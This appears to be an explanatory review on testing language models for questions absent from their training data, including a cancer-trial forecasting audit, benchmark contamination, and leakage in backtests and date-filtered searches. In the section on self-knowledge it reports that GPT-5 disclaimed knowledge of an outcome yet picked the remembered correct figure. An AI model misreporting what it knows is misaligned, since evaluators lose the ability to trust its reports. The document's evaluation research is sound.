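# Validating language models for scientific and regulatory questions absent from their training data

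## Why is a model hard to test on questions its training data does not answer?

Validating a language model means finding out how far people can rely on its answers for a particular purpose. A language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns extracted from a very large body of writing. Testers usually ask the model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. But scientists and regulators often want to use models on questions that nobody has answered yet or whose answers are not yet public, such as whether a newly opened drug trial will run to completion, whether a new compound harms the liver, or whether an open mathematical conjecture is true. The usual test works poorly for these questions, partly because of how developers build the models.

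### Training and the training cutoff

Developers train a language model in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, developers gather text from across the internet, filter it, remove duplicates and run it through a neural network, a large array of units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. When the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the weights, and over billions or trillions of examples they come to store much of what the text contains. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on smaller datasets and rewarding desirable outputs. Developers keep most details of the training data secret. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, lists public internet material, public and private datasets, some user data and text generated by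 other models, but outsiders cannot check whether a particular document was included.

A trained model can draw on its weights and on any text that a user or search tool supplies with the question. Its training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, the training data contains little or nothing. The models that Fezzi (2026) tested on cancer trials in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a published cutoff of 1 December 2025, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, with a cutoff of March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a cutoff of June 2026.

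Training cutoff dates are less definite than they look. An April 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model. The first is a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. The second, which is the same or later, is the cutoff for the training data as a whole. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these dates are August 2025 and January 2026. Cutoffs can also differ between training stages. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives a cutoff of September 2025 for the text used to pre-train Nemotron 3 Ultra, but May 2026 for the material used in post-training. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources reviewed.

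Asking the model for its training cutoff does not help much either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' stated cutoffs with the models' own answers and with estimates from testing. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025 and the model's own answer was April 2024, while testing showed two breaks in its knowledge, in February 2023 and December 2024. A model's knowledge therefore probably declines in steps before it ends.

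A model's training data may also run past its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year. The model's answer was that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers added an instruction stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. They advise treating a stated cutoff as a guideline and leaving a margin of a few months after it. The model's release date is a firm upper limit on how recent its information can be, provided that nobody has since added newer information to its standing instructions.

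### Why the answer key is the difficulty

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, normally with an answer key that testers use to score the model's answers. When the questions are multiple-choice, a computer does the scoring. In *EAIRA*, a method for evaluating AI research assistants, Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) contrast the fixed questions and known solutions of such benchmarks with the problems researchers bring from their own work, whose solutions may be unknown.

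An answer key can take other forms. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real software faults. For each fault, the model receives a description and the unrepaired code, and it succeeds if its repair passes automatic checks that it cannot see. A human programmer has already written and published a repair for each fault.

A benchmark score is reliable only if the answer key is right and the model has not seen it before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company would stop reporting scores on this benchmark, which it had created, because neither condition held. Every leading model it tested could reproduce, for some problems, either the published repair or exact details of the problem's wording. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's identification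 number. OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct repairs.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. The examiner can't tell them apart from the score alone. With a language model, the examiner also doesn't know what was in the training data.

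Keeping a test private stops its questions from entering the training data, but a model can still learn the answers from other sources. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private test in clinical genetics whose writers drew on published case reports. The test never leaked, but the reports are on the web, so a model may have learned the answers from them. The same problem can arise when a tester writes a new question asking which gene causes a disease, using only evidence from before the link was discovered. If the model's training data runs past the year of the discovery, it may already include the answer.

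This problem is worst in expert fields. An answer key in medicine or toxicology is trustworthy largely because specialists have published and debated the evidence behind it, but published evidence can end up in the next model's training data. Testers can avoid this by choosing questions with no published answer, as *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does with 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange's web forums, but they then have no answer key to grade against.

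### Unseen, pending and unobservable answers

How bad this is depends on why the answer is missing.

Some answers exist but the model has not seen them, because they were written down after its training cutoff or are held privately. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses abstracts of biology papers published after the tested models came out, turning each into a question about a hypothesis and an answer giving the finding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to use private data. Its *FAQs* on its AI Technology Evaluation programme describe tests on sequestered data, including genomic data, starting in summer 2026. Testers can score a model against unseen answers immediately, provided they can show that the answers never reached the model. Published answers do not meet this condition for long, since the next model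 may train on them and a model with a search tool can look them up.

Other answers are pending, meaning they do not exist yet but will. Examples are whether a trial now recruiting patients will finish and what an experiment already on the laboratory's schedule will show. Testers can run a prospective test on such questions by recording the model's prediction now and scoring it when the outcome arrives. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard for judging a forecaster. However, the wait can run to months or years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Open conjectures fit this category less well because nobody can say when a proof or a counterexample will come, though either would settle the question as soon as a person or machine found it.

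Other answers are unobservable, meaning that no one expects to see them directly. The standard example is lifetime harm from low exposure to a new chemical. Suppose the exposure causes one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime, and 40% of people develop cancer anyway. A study that followed 100,000 exposed people until they died would expect about 40,001 cases instead of 40,000, but chance alone would commonly shift the total by about 150, so even lifelong follow-up could not reliably reveal the extra case. Evaluators can check such an answer only indirectly, for example by testing whether the cited studies support each step of the reasoning and whether the same method gives correct results for chemicals whose harm is large enough to measure.

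Whether a question is a fair test depends on the model and the date as well as the question, because the same question can change category. A trial's outcome is pending while the trial runs, becomes unseen for existing models when the sponsor reports it, and is in the training data of models built a year later.

### What makes a question regulatory

A question is regulatory if its answer supports either an authority's decision or a case submitted to an authority, and if an error would harm third parties. For example, a medicines agency might decide whether a company may sell a drug, or a chemicals agency might set a workplace exposure limit. The third parties are the patients who take the drug or the workers exposed to the chemical, who did not ask the question and will probably never see the model's answer.

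The evidence needed to trust a model's answer depends on how the answer will be used. A chemist with a thousand candidate compounds may ask a model which ones are likely to harm the liver, and a model that is right four times in five could be very useful, because laboratory tests will catch many of its mistakes. If a company gives an agency the same prediction in place of a laboratory test, the mistakes reach patients, and a false alarm can keep a good drug from people who need it. The agency has to know how often the model errs on similar compounds when used this way, which is why regulators tie their demands to the model's specific role, or context of use. A good average score on a broad benchmark gives the agency little information about that error rate. There is also no established procedure for the agency to borrow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,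 which requested comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks through March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

Regulators face questions of fact and questions of judgement, which need different tests. Whether a drug is safe is a question of fact, but it is also partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and no test of a model's accuracy can settle that part. The answer to a question of fact may be known but absent from the model's training data, not yet known, or impossible to observe.

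Other questions are about the rules themselves, such as what a newly adopted regulation requires of an importer. All or most of the answer is in the regulation's text. If the authority adopted the text after the model's cutoff, the answer is unseen, but anyone can give the model the document and compare its reply with the wording. Without the document, the model may fluently reproduce the previous version of the rule, which may well be in its training data, with no sign that it is out of date. Where the wording is unclear, part of the answer is pending until the authority issues guidance or a court rules.

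### Three measures for forecasts

Many answers to these questions are probabilities, so testers need a way to score a reply such as "80%". Three measures are common in this field. The table uses a model's forecasts of the chance that each of five invented trials will be completed. The last two columns show the effect of halving every forecast.

| Trial | Outcome | Forecast | Squared gap | Halved forecast | Squared gap |
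|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completed | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | Completed | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| C | Completed | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| D | Stopped | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| E | Stopped | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three completed trials (A, B and C) and two stopped trials (D and E) make six pairs. The completed trial has the higher forecast in four of them, because A has a higher forecast than both D and E, while B and C have higher forecasts than only E. The AUC is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. A tie would count as half. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving them all leaves it at 0.67.

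The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The original forecasts in the table average 0.198. The halved ones average 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

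A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In Fezzi's sample of 675 cancer trials, 75.4% ran to completion. A forecaster who knew only that figure and always answered 0.754 would score 0.246² = 0.061 on each completed trial and 0.754² = 0.569 on each stopped one, for an average of 0.754 × 0.061 + 0.246 × 0.569, or about 0.185. A model's probabilities are useful on those trials only if they score below 0.185. For an event that happens 5% of the time, the equivalent baseline is 0.048, so a very low Brier score on rare harms may reflect no skill.

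A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. To measure calibration, testers group similar forecasts and compare each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. Suppose a model gives 90% to 100 events, of which 75 occur, and 60% to another 100, of which 55 occur. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, and their average, 10 points, is the expected calibration error. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell cases apart. For example, the forecaster who always answers 75.4% is perfectly calibrated on Fezzi's trials but has an AUC of 0.5.

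## Why do tests on past cases overstate a model's skill?

The quickest way to test a forecaster is a backtest, which asks it to predict past events as if from an earlier date. The outcomes are already known, so testers can score the forecasts at once. But a backtest measures forecasting skill only if the model has no information from after the earlier date. Researchers call it leakage when information about the answer reaches the model before the test. The question itself may contain a clue written after the event. The model may also have read about the outcome in training, in which case it can recall the answer instead of working it out.

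Fezzi's audit of cancer-trial forecasts found both problems in one ordinary-looking test. It then tested the same models on trials that ended later.

### The cancer-trial audit

In October 2026 Fezzi downloaded the records of Phase 3 cancer trials with posted results from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry. Phase 3 trials are large, late-stage studies that usually come before a drug's approval. The 675 trials that started after 2015 formed the test set, and 166 of them had stopped early. The 1,691 older trials were the training data for a gradient-boosted tree, a conventional statistical model that combines many simple decision rules. The tree is a useful control because its training data included nothing about the test trials, so it cannot have memorized their outcomes.

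Four language models received a description of each trial's design, including the disease, treatments, main outcome measures, number of patients, type of sponsor and eligibility rules. The description left out the trial's title and registry number. Each model had to give a probability, from 0 to 100, that the trial would be completed. The table gives each forecaster's AUC on these past trials and on two later sets, and the share of past trials for which the model could supply the registry number.

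| Forecaster | Past trials, full record | Past trials, no enrolment figure | Registry number supplied | 136 trials final from 1 Dec 2025 | 43 trials final from 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.899 | 69% | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 63% | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.828 | 43% | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.716 | 46% | 0.574 | 0.634 |
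| Gradient-boosted tree | 0.716 | 0.556 | n/a | 0.566 | 0.507 |

Claude's high score of 0.923 on the full records is not reliable evidence that it is good at telling good trial designs from bad ones, and most of the audit is about why.

### How the enrolment figure reveals the outcome

When a sponsor registers a trial, it enters the number of patients it plans to enrol. Once the trial ends, the registry shows the number who actually enrolled. If a sponsor plans for 400 patients but stops the trial after enrolling 150, the current record shows 150. A forecaster working from that record has a figure that did not exist until the outcome was known.

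ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version of a record, so Fezzi could compare planned with actual enrolment. The median completed trial enrolled 1.02 times its planned number, and the median stopped trial 0.47 times. Ranking the trials by this ratio alone gives an AUC of 0.755, higher than the tree's AUC using all its fields. Actual enrolment alone gives 0.659. Planned enrolment, the only one of these figures available when a trial starts, gives 0.455, which is no better than guessing.

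Removing the enrolment figure lowered the tree's AUC from 0.716 to 0.556, so the leaked figure had accounted for about three-quarters of the tree's margin over guessing. The language models' AUCs fell by only 0.024 to 0.051. Testing on the full records therefore overstates every forecaster's skill and understates the language models' advantage over the tree. Other edits to the records mattered little, since with enrolment left out, the language models scored about the same on the current records as on the versions that sponsors first registered.

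### Testing whether a model recognises the case

The models' scores held up without the enrolment figure partly because the models had another source of information. Fezzi looked for it with a recognition probe, a prompt that tests whether a model can identify a case from its description. Fezzi gave the model the trial's design fields, without the title, registry number or enrolment figure, and asked whether it recognised the trial and, if so, for its name, number and outcome.

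Nobody can work out the eight digits of a ClinicalTrials.gov number from a trial's design, so a correct number is strong evidence that the model has memorised the trial. Claude gave the exact number for 468 of the 675 trials (69%), and Gemini had the lowest rate, at 43%. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was far less informative, because every model answered yes for at least 89% of the trials.

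The models also remembered many outcomes. When a model gave a definite outcome, it matched the registry 72–87% of the time, depending on the model. Used as forecasts, these remembered outcomes had AUCs of 0.72–0.82. The models tended to err by remembering trials as failures. Of the trials that Claude remembered as terminated, 30% had actually been completed, compared with 53% for DeepSeek.

In another version of the test, the models received only the registry number and title and were invited to use whatever they remembered. Claude scored 0.887, against 0.899 with the whole design except enrolment, and no model's score differed by more than 0.016 between the two versions. Given a trial's identity, the eligibility rules, outcome measures and other details added nothing measurable. Some of the score may reflect legitimate knowledge, because a title usually names the drug and the disease. The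 disease and treatments alone were enough for AUCs of 0.73–0.87, and an experienced oncologist could also make a fair guess from them. Tests on past trials cannot show how much of the score came from general knowledge of a drug class and how much from memory of the particular trial.

Removing the recognised trials does not solve the problem. Claude scored 0.919 on trials whose eight-digit numbers it could give and 0.849 on the rest, but a model can remember a trial's outcome without remembering its number. So recall may have affected results even on the 178 trials whose numbers no model could give. Testers need either a statistical correction for leakage or outcomes from after the models' training.

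### Why the posting date is the wrong date

A common check for recall is to sort the trials by result date and see whether the model does worse on the newest ones. If the tree also does worse on those, the tester may conclude that they are simply harder.

Fezzi's trials seem to pass this check. Without enrolment data, Claude scored 0.915 on trials with results posted by 2022, 0.887 on those from 2023–24 and 0.886 on those from 2025 onwards. The tree, using the full records, fell from 0.789 in the oldest group to 0.550 in the newest. These scores suggest, but don't establish, that Claude coped well with harder trials it had never seen.

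Claude could have seen nearly all of the test trials during training. Every trial had reached its primary completion, when the last patient is assessed for the main outcome, by 16 December 2025, about six months before Claude's training cutoff. Sponsors typically post results about a year after a trial completes, but news of the outcome can come out earlier. Claude also gave the exact registry number for 66% of the newest group, almost the same share as for the oldest. Its scores were steady across the three groups, which is what recall would produce if Claude remembered trials from all of them.

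The date when an outcome first became public can be hard to find. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for the earliest mention of trial results and found that the official registry can lag years behind. When they checked 50 trials by hand, spending up to four hours on each, they found one whose partial results seemed to appear in a blurry photo of a conference poster that the lead investigator had posted on LinkedIn.

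The tree did worse on the newest trials because its leaked clue, enrolment, no longer separated stopped trials from completed ones. In the oldest group, stopped trials had enrolled a median of 63 patients and completed trials 311, so low enrolment was a strong sign that a trial had stopped. In the newest group, stopped trials had run for longer before stopping and had enrolled a median of 358, compared with 228.5 for completed trials. Enrolment alone had an AUC of 0.739 in the oldest group and 0.490 in the newest. The tree's decline therefore doesn't show whether the newest trials were harder to predict.

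### Trials that ended after the cutoffs

Fezzi then assembled 136 other cancer trials whose registry status first changed to completed or terminated on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's published cutoff. Thirty-five were terminated. The prompts used the last version of each record before the change, without the enrolment figure.

Every model did worse. Claude fell from 0.899 to 0.722, keeping a little over half of its earlier margin over guessing. Its 95% interval, which allows for chance in which trials were sampled, was 0.636 to 0.804. GPT-5.5 scored 0.647 and also did better than guessing, but Gemini's 0.590 and DeepSeek's 0.574 could have been due to chance. Claude led the tree by 0.156, but the interval for that lead, −0.007 to 0.305, just includes zero.

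These figures estimate forecasting skill more credibly than those from past trials, but the drop does not isolate the effect of recall. The later trials were still open in late 2025 and may have been harder to predict. Some of their outcomes may also have been public for a long time, because sponsors can be slow to update the registry. Twenty-seven of the 136 trials had reached primary completion before 2024. The models ranked in the same order on a stricter set of 83 trials that excluded those with an early primary completion.

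Of the 136 trials, 93 also became final before the end of June 2026, so Claude could have read about them. The other 43 became final after every published cutoff, and only 9 of those had stopped. Claude's AUC on the 43 was 0.824 (interval 0.688 to 0.935), higher than on the larger set. That AUC is fragile because it depends on so few stopped trials. Each of the nine accounts for a ninth of the comparisons, so moving one from one end of Claude's ranking to the other would change the AUC by 0.11.

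### Comparing models with different cutoffs

The models' different cutoffs allow another test of whether recall explains why some do better than others. For example, a trial that became final in February 2026 falls after GPT-5.5's cutoff but before Claude's. If Claude beats GPT-5.5 because of recall, its lead should be largest on such trials and smaller on trials that neither model could have seen. Fezzi made three such comparisons, each using the same 43 trials from July 2026 onwards as the unseen set.

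| Comparison | Trials only the first model could have seen | Lead on those trials | Lead on the 43 unseen trials | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude over GPT-5.5 | 93 (Dec 2025–June 2026) | +0.010 | +0.237 | −0.227 (−0.447 to −0.042) |
| Claude over Gemini | 43 (April–June 2026) | +0.074 | +0.302 | −0.228 (−0.468 to +0.013) |
| Gemini over GPT-5.5 | 50 (Dec 2025–March 2026) | −0.122 | −0.065 | −0.057 (−0.254 to +0.154) |

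If recall explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, the numbers in the last column would be positive, but all three are negative. The lead was close to zero on the trials that only Claude could have seen and large on the trials that neither model could have seen. This is evidence against recall as the reason Claude did better, but it does not show that the models answered the past trials without recall. The recognition probe had already found plenty of it there. If two models remember equally well, recall inflates both scores without changing the gap between them.

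The agreement among the three results is also weaker evidence than it seems. All three comparisons depend on the same nine stopped trials, so if Claude was lucky on those, both of its comparisons shift together. Only one of the three intervals excludes zero.

It is also uncertain which trials each model "could have seen". In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) estimated where models' knowledge ends by repeatedly asking them for the outcome in a given month and finding the last month for which they still tended to recall one. Seven models had both an official cutoff and a measurable one, and for five of them the measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier. GPT-5.5's measured cutoff was June 2025, six months before its published one. Jia did not test Claude Opus 5.5, but the measured cutoffs of two other Claude models were three and four months early. If the same is true of Opus 5.5, it had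 little knowledge of the later part of the window meant to reveal its recall, which makes a small lead in that window less surprising. The problem may be worse for Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the model card for the next version, lists a cutoff of March 2026, but with a caveat that knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025.

Wang and colleagues asked models whether a trial's treatment worked, and their results were closer to what we would expect from recall. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a cutoff of August 2025, beat both GPT-5 and the smaller o3-mini on four of six measures for trials whose results first appeared after January 2025, some of which it could have read about. It came top on none of the measures for trials whose results appeared after August 2025. The change in ranking is more informative than the change in scores, because some of the later questions were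 harder for all three models. This is only one model on two sets of trials, and neither study shows how much recall contributes to the differences between models.

### Completion is not success

Even a perfect score on Fezzi's test would not mean that a model could tell which drugs work, because a trial can finish and show that the drug is useless, or stop for reasons unrelated to the drug. Among the 434 stopped trials in the full dataset, the stated reason was recruitment problems for 28.1% and business, funding or administrative reasons for 16.6%. It was lack of efficacy for only 15.7% and safety for 8.3%. Nine trials stopped after July 2026, one with a stated reason that mentioned an interim analysis of results and the others for reasons such as funding, recruitment and drug supply. The forecasts may help a sponsor plan a trial, but they don't show a medicines agency whether a drug works.

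A model can also have a good AUC and still give poor probabilities. On the full records, DeepSeek ranked trials better than chance but gave 85% of them a probability of exactly 0 or 100%. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 obtained by predicting the average completion rate for every trial. Fezzi discloses that Claude, one of the models under test, helped to write the analysis code and the text. The audit includes every prompt and reply, so others can recheck the scores without querying the models again. This matters because Google replaced the Gemini model behind the same name between the two rounds of testing.

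### Questions and searches that reveal the answer

Similar faults affect backtests in other fields. Paleka and colleagues examined tests of general forecasting, mostly on politics, economics and current events, and found that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can include the question because her death in 2022 settled it. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

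A test question can reveal its answer if no other answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues (2024) had this flaw, as did at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues (2025). Testers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by that day. The same problem can affect a backtest on drug trials. If testers include only trials with a final status, a trial due to run until 2030 can enter the test only by stopping early.

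Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from the same dataset, without giving it any news, and it got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

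Search tools can also leak information from after the forecast date. Testers often let a model search the web but limit the results to pages from before that date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, with results limited to January to September of that year. They got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. The order of results can leak information too. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

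El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff date. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each through Google's date filter. A language model graded the pages for leaks, and its grades agreed reasonably well with those of human checkers. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2016 article whose text contained no leak, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

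On 93 questions for which the search had turned up the answer, a model's Brier score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. With no pages at all, the score was 0.244, about the same as with clean pages. El Lahib and colleagues chose these questions because each had a page with the answer, so a typical benchmark would show a smaller effect. But a tester who saw only the 0.108 could not tell that the model had read the answers.

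Even when a model's stated cutoff is correct, a chatbot built on it may have access to later facts through its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked copy of the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app, whose model had a cutoff of November 2024. The instructions reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had become president on 20 January 2025. In a backtest run through the app on questions about the 2024 election, the model would have received the answer along with every question.

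A backtest can also reward overconfidence, even without leakage. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a set of coins that all share the same bias, which is equally likely to be two-thirds heads or one-third heads. A forecaster who doesn't know which should say 50% for every toss, for a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who guesses that the coins favor heads and always says 67% will average 0.22 if the guess is right and 0.33 if it is wrong. This second strategy does worse on average, at 0.28, but beats the first whenever the guess is right. Many real questions also share a hidden cause, such as who wins an election or whether a drug class turns out to be unsafe. When testers compare many models over a single period, the top model may have made a lucky bet. Testing over several separate periods makes this less likely.

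### Do models know where their own knowledge ends?

If stated cutoffs are unreliable, a tester might ask the model whether it already knows each answer and drop the questions that get a yes. Another common approach is to tell the model to answer as if the date were earlier. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts were monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

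For each fact, the models first had to choose the correct value from three or four options. A separate question listed each value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with a statement that it was guessing. The last version added an instruction to assume that the date was the end of the previous month.

A model can sometimes get these questions right without remembering anything. Many figures barely change from month to month, so repeating the previous value is often correct. The Federal Reserve, for example, left rates unchanged in 78% of months. The researchers left out the figures that a model could get right by repetition and gave equal weight to rate rises, rate cuts and no change. That left 1,340 facts for measuring knowledge, on which guessing would score about 27%.

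| Model | Correct answers | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% |

GPT-5 reported knowing half as many facts as it got right. It was correct on 95% of the facts it reported knowing, but its denials were little use for removing facts it already knew from a backtest. Qian and colleagues dropped every fact that GPT-5 reported knowing. Among the remaining facts, it still got 75% right on those from before its measured knowledge cutoff. It got 33% right on later facts, where it could only infer or guess, and most of the difference is probably due to recall.

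Telling GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date did not remove its knowledge of later events. The share of answers claiming knowledge of the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only went from 76% to 75%. When asked to predict Intel's closing price for January 2021 as if it were still December 2020, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of the outcome but picked the correct figure of $55.51, which a backtest would count as a successful forecast.

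A model's stated cutoff can also be later than the point where its knowledge ends. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the middle of 2021, but it kept responding that it knew the answers until early 2023, seven quarters later. Its developer's stated cutoff is December 2023. A tester who relied on that date would exclude two and a half years of facts on which the model's accuracy was at chance. For GPT-5, all three dates fell in the same quarter.

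These results come from multiple-choice questions about one country's economy, and the models are older than those in Fezzi's audit. A model's knowledge of clinical trials may end at a different date from its knowledge of share prices, so a tester would need to repeat the measurement with dated facts from the field being tested.

Giving a model a date may even lead it to use what it remembers about that period. Jia gave models real monthly data on the US economy with false dates, shifted by five and a half years, and asked for predictions about the stock market. The predictions of all six 2026 models in the study tended to follow the false date, becoming more pessimistic when it fell in a crisis such as that of 2008. A general memory of how the period went was enough to change the forecasts, even without memory of the outcome of any particular question.

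## Can the effect of remembered answers be measured and removed?

Qian and colleagues found that a model cannot reliably report what it remembers, so testers might instead estimate how much its memory adds to its score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats a backtest score as a mixture of skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the test is meant to measure. Recency means that a model legitimately knows more about the background to events near its training cutoff than about events long before or after it. Recency and leakage are hard to separate because both depend on the cutoff.

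### A check that clean models fail

The usual check for leakage is whether a model's scores drop after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check where recall should have been impossible. Their questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and had crowd forecasts because they were drawn from prediction markets and similar sites. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions settled at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff and split them into an older and a newer half. They scored each answer by subtracting the model's Brier score from the crowd's.

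Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who mistook the midpoint for the training cutoff would have concluded that all four had been trained on the answers.

The size of the gap depended on how long a period the questions covered. When the researchers gave all five models the same questions, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They take this as a sign that the stated cutoffs were right, since a model with later training data should have stood out. This is only partial reassurance, because GPT-5's stated cutoff is September 2024, and a test starting in March 2026 would not reveal training data from 2025.

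Comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff can also miss leakage, so similar scores don't show that a test is clean. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, models do worse on problems released after their cutoffs. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) report in *Test of Time* that this drop disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems, although the underlying problems were the same.

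### Why more questions do not help

Suppose a model's average Brier score on events before its cutoff is *m*, and that it would have scored *h* using only legitimate information. The inflation is *h* − *m*. The backtest measures only *m*, because the model could use remembered answers on every question.

If recall does not make the forecasts worse on average, *h* is at least *m*. It is also at most 1, the worst possible Brier score. The inflation therefore lies between 0 and 1 − *m*, and Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in this range is consistent with the same forecasts and outcomes. For a model that scores 0.15, the range is 0 to 0.85. Asking another 10,000 questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but would not narrow the range.

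The top of the range is implausible, because it would require honest forecasts that were always certain and always wrong. A tester might reasonably assume that honest forecasts would do no worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. This narrows the range to between 0 and 0.10. But at 0.10 the model has no skill, so even with this assumption the backtest cannot establish that it has any.

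### How much a partial memory is worth

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Suppose its honest forecast is *p*, the outcome is *y* (1 or 0), and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome. The new forecast is (1 − *w*)*p* + *wy*, and its distance from the outcome is (1 − *w*) times the original distance. The Brier score therefore falls from *b*₀ = (*p* − *y*)² to (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The saving is

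*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀·*w*(2 − *w*).

For example, if an event happens, a forecast of 0.3 made without recall scores 0.7² = 0.49. With *w* = 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.65 and scores 0.35² = 0.1225. The score falls by 0.3675, which is 75% of the reduction that perfect recall would give. With *w* = 0.3, the figure is still 51%.

How much a remembered answer improves the score also depends on how wrong the model's forecast would have been without it. If the model would have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, perfect recall could improve the score by only 0.01. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on surprising outcomes, which are often the ones testers most want a model to predict. Testers can't estimate the inflation well from the average rate of remembered questions unless they also know which questions were remembered.

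The formula assumes that memory always moves a forecast towards the truth, but in the cancer-trial audit the models recalled many completed trials as terminated. Such errors worsen a model's score and can partly hide the benefit of its correct memories.

### Two ways to estimate the inflation

Testers need information from outside the backtest to estimate how much remembered answers inflate its scores. Zhang and Stadie adapt two methods that economists use to estimate the effects of policies.

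Regression discontinuity compares a model's error on questions settled shortly before its training cutoff with its error on questions settled shortly after. The model's legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually, whereas its recall of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error there is an estimate of the leakage. The method assumes that nothing else, such as the difficulty of the questions, changes abruptly at the same time. Its main weakness is that a small rise does not rule out more leakage on questions settled earlier. The rise may be small because the training data contain little about the last few weeks before the cutoff, or because some later outcomes, such as an election with a clear favourite, were practically decided before it.

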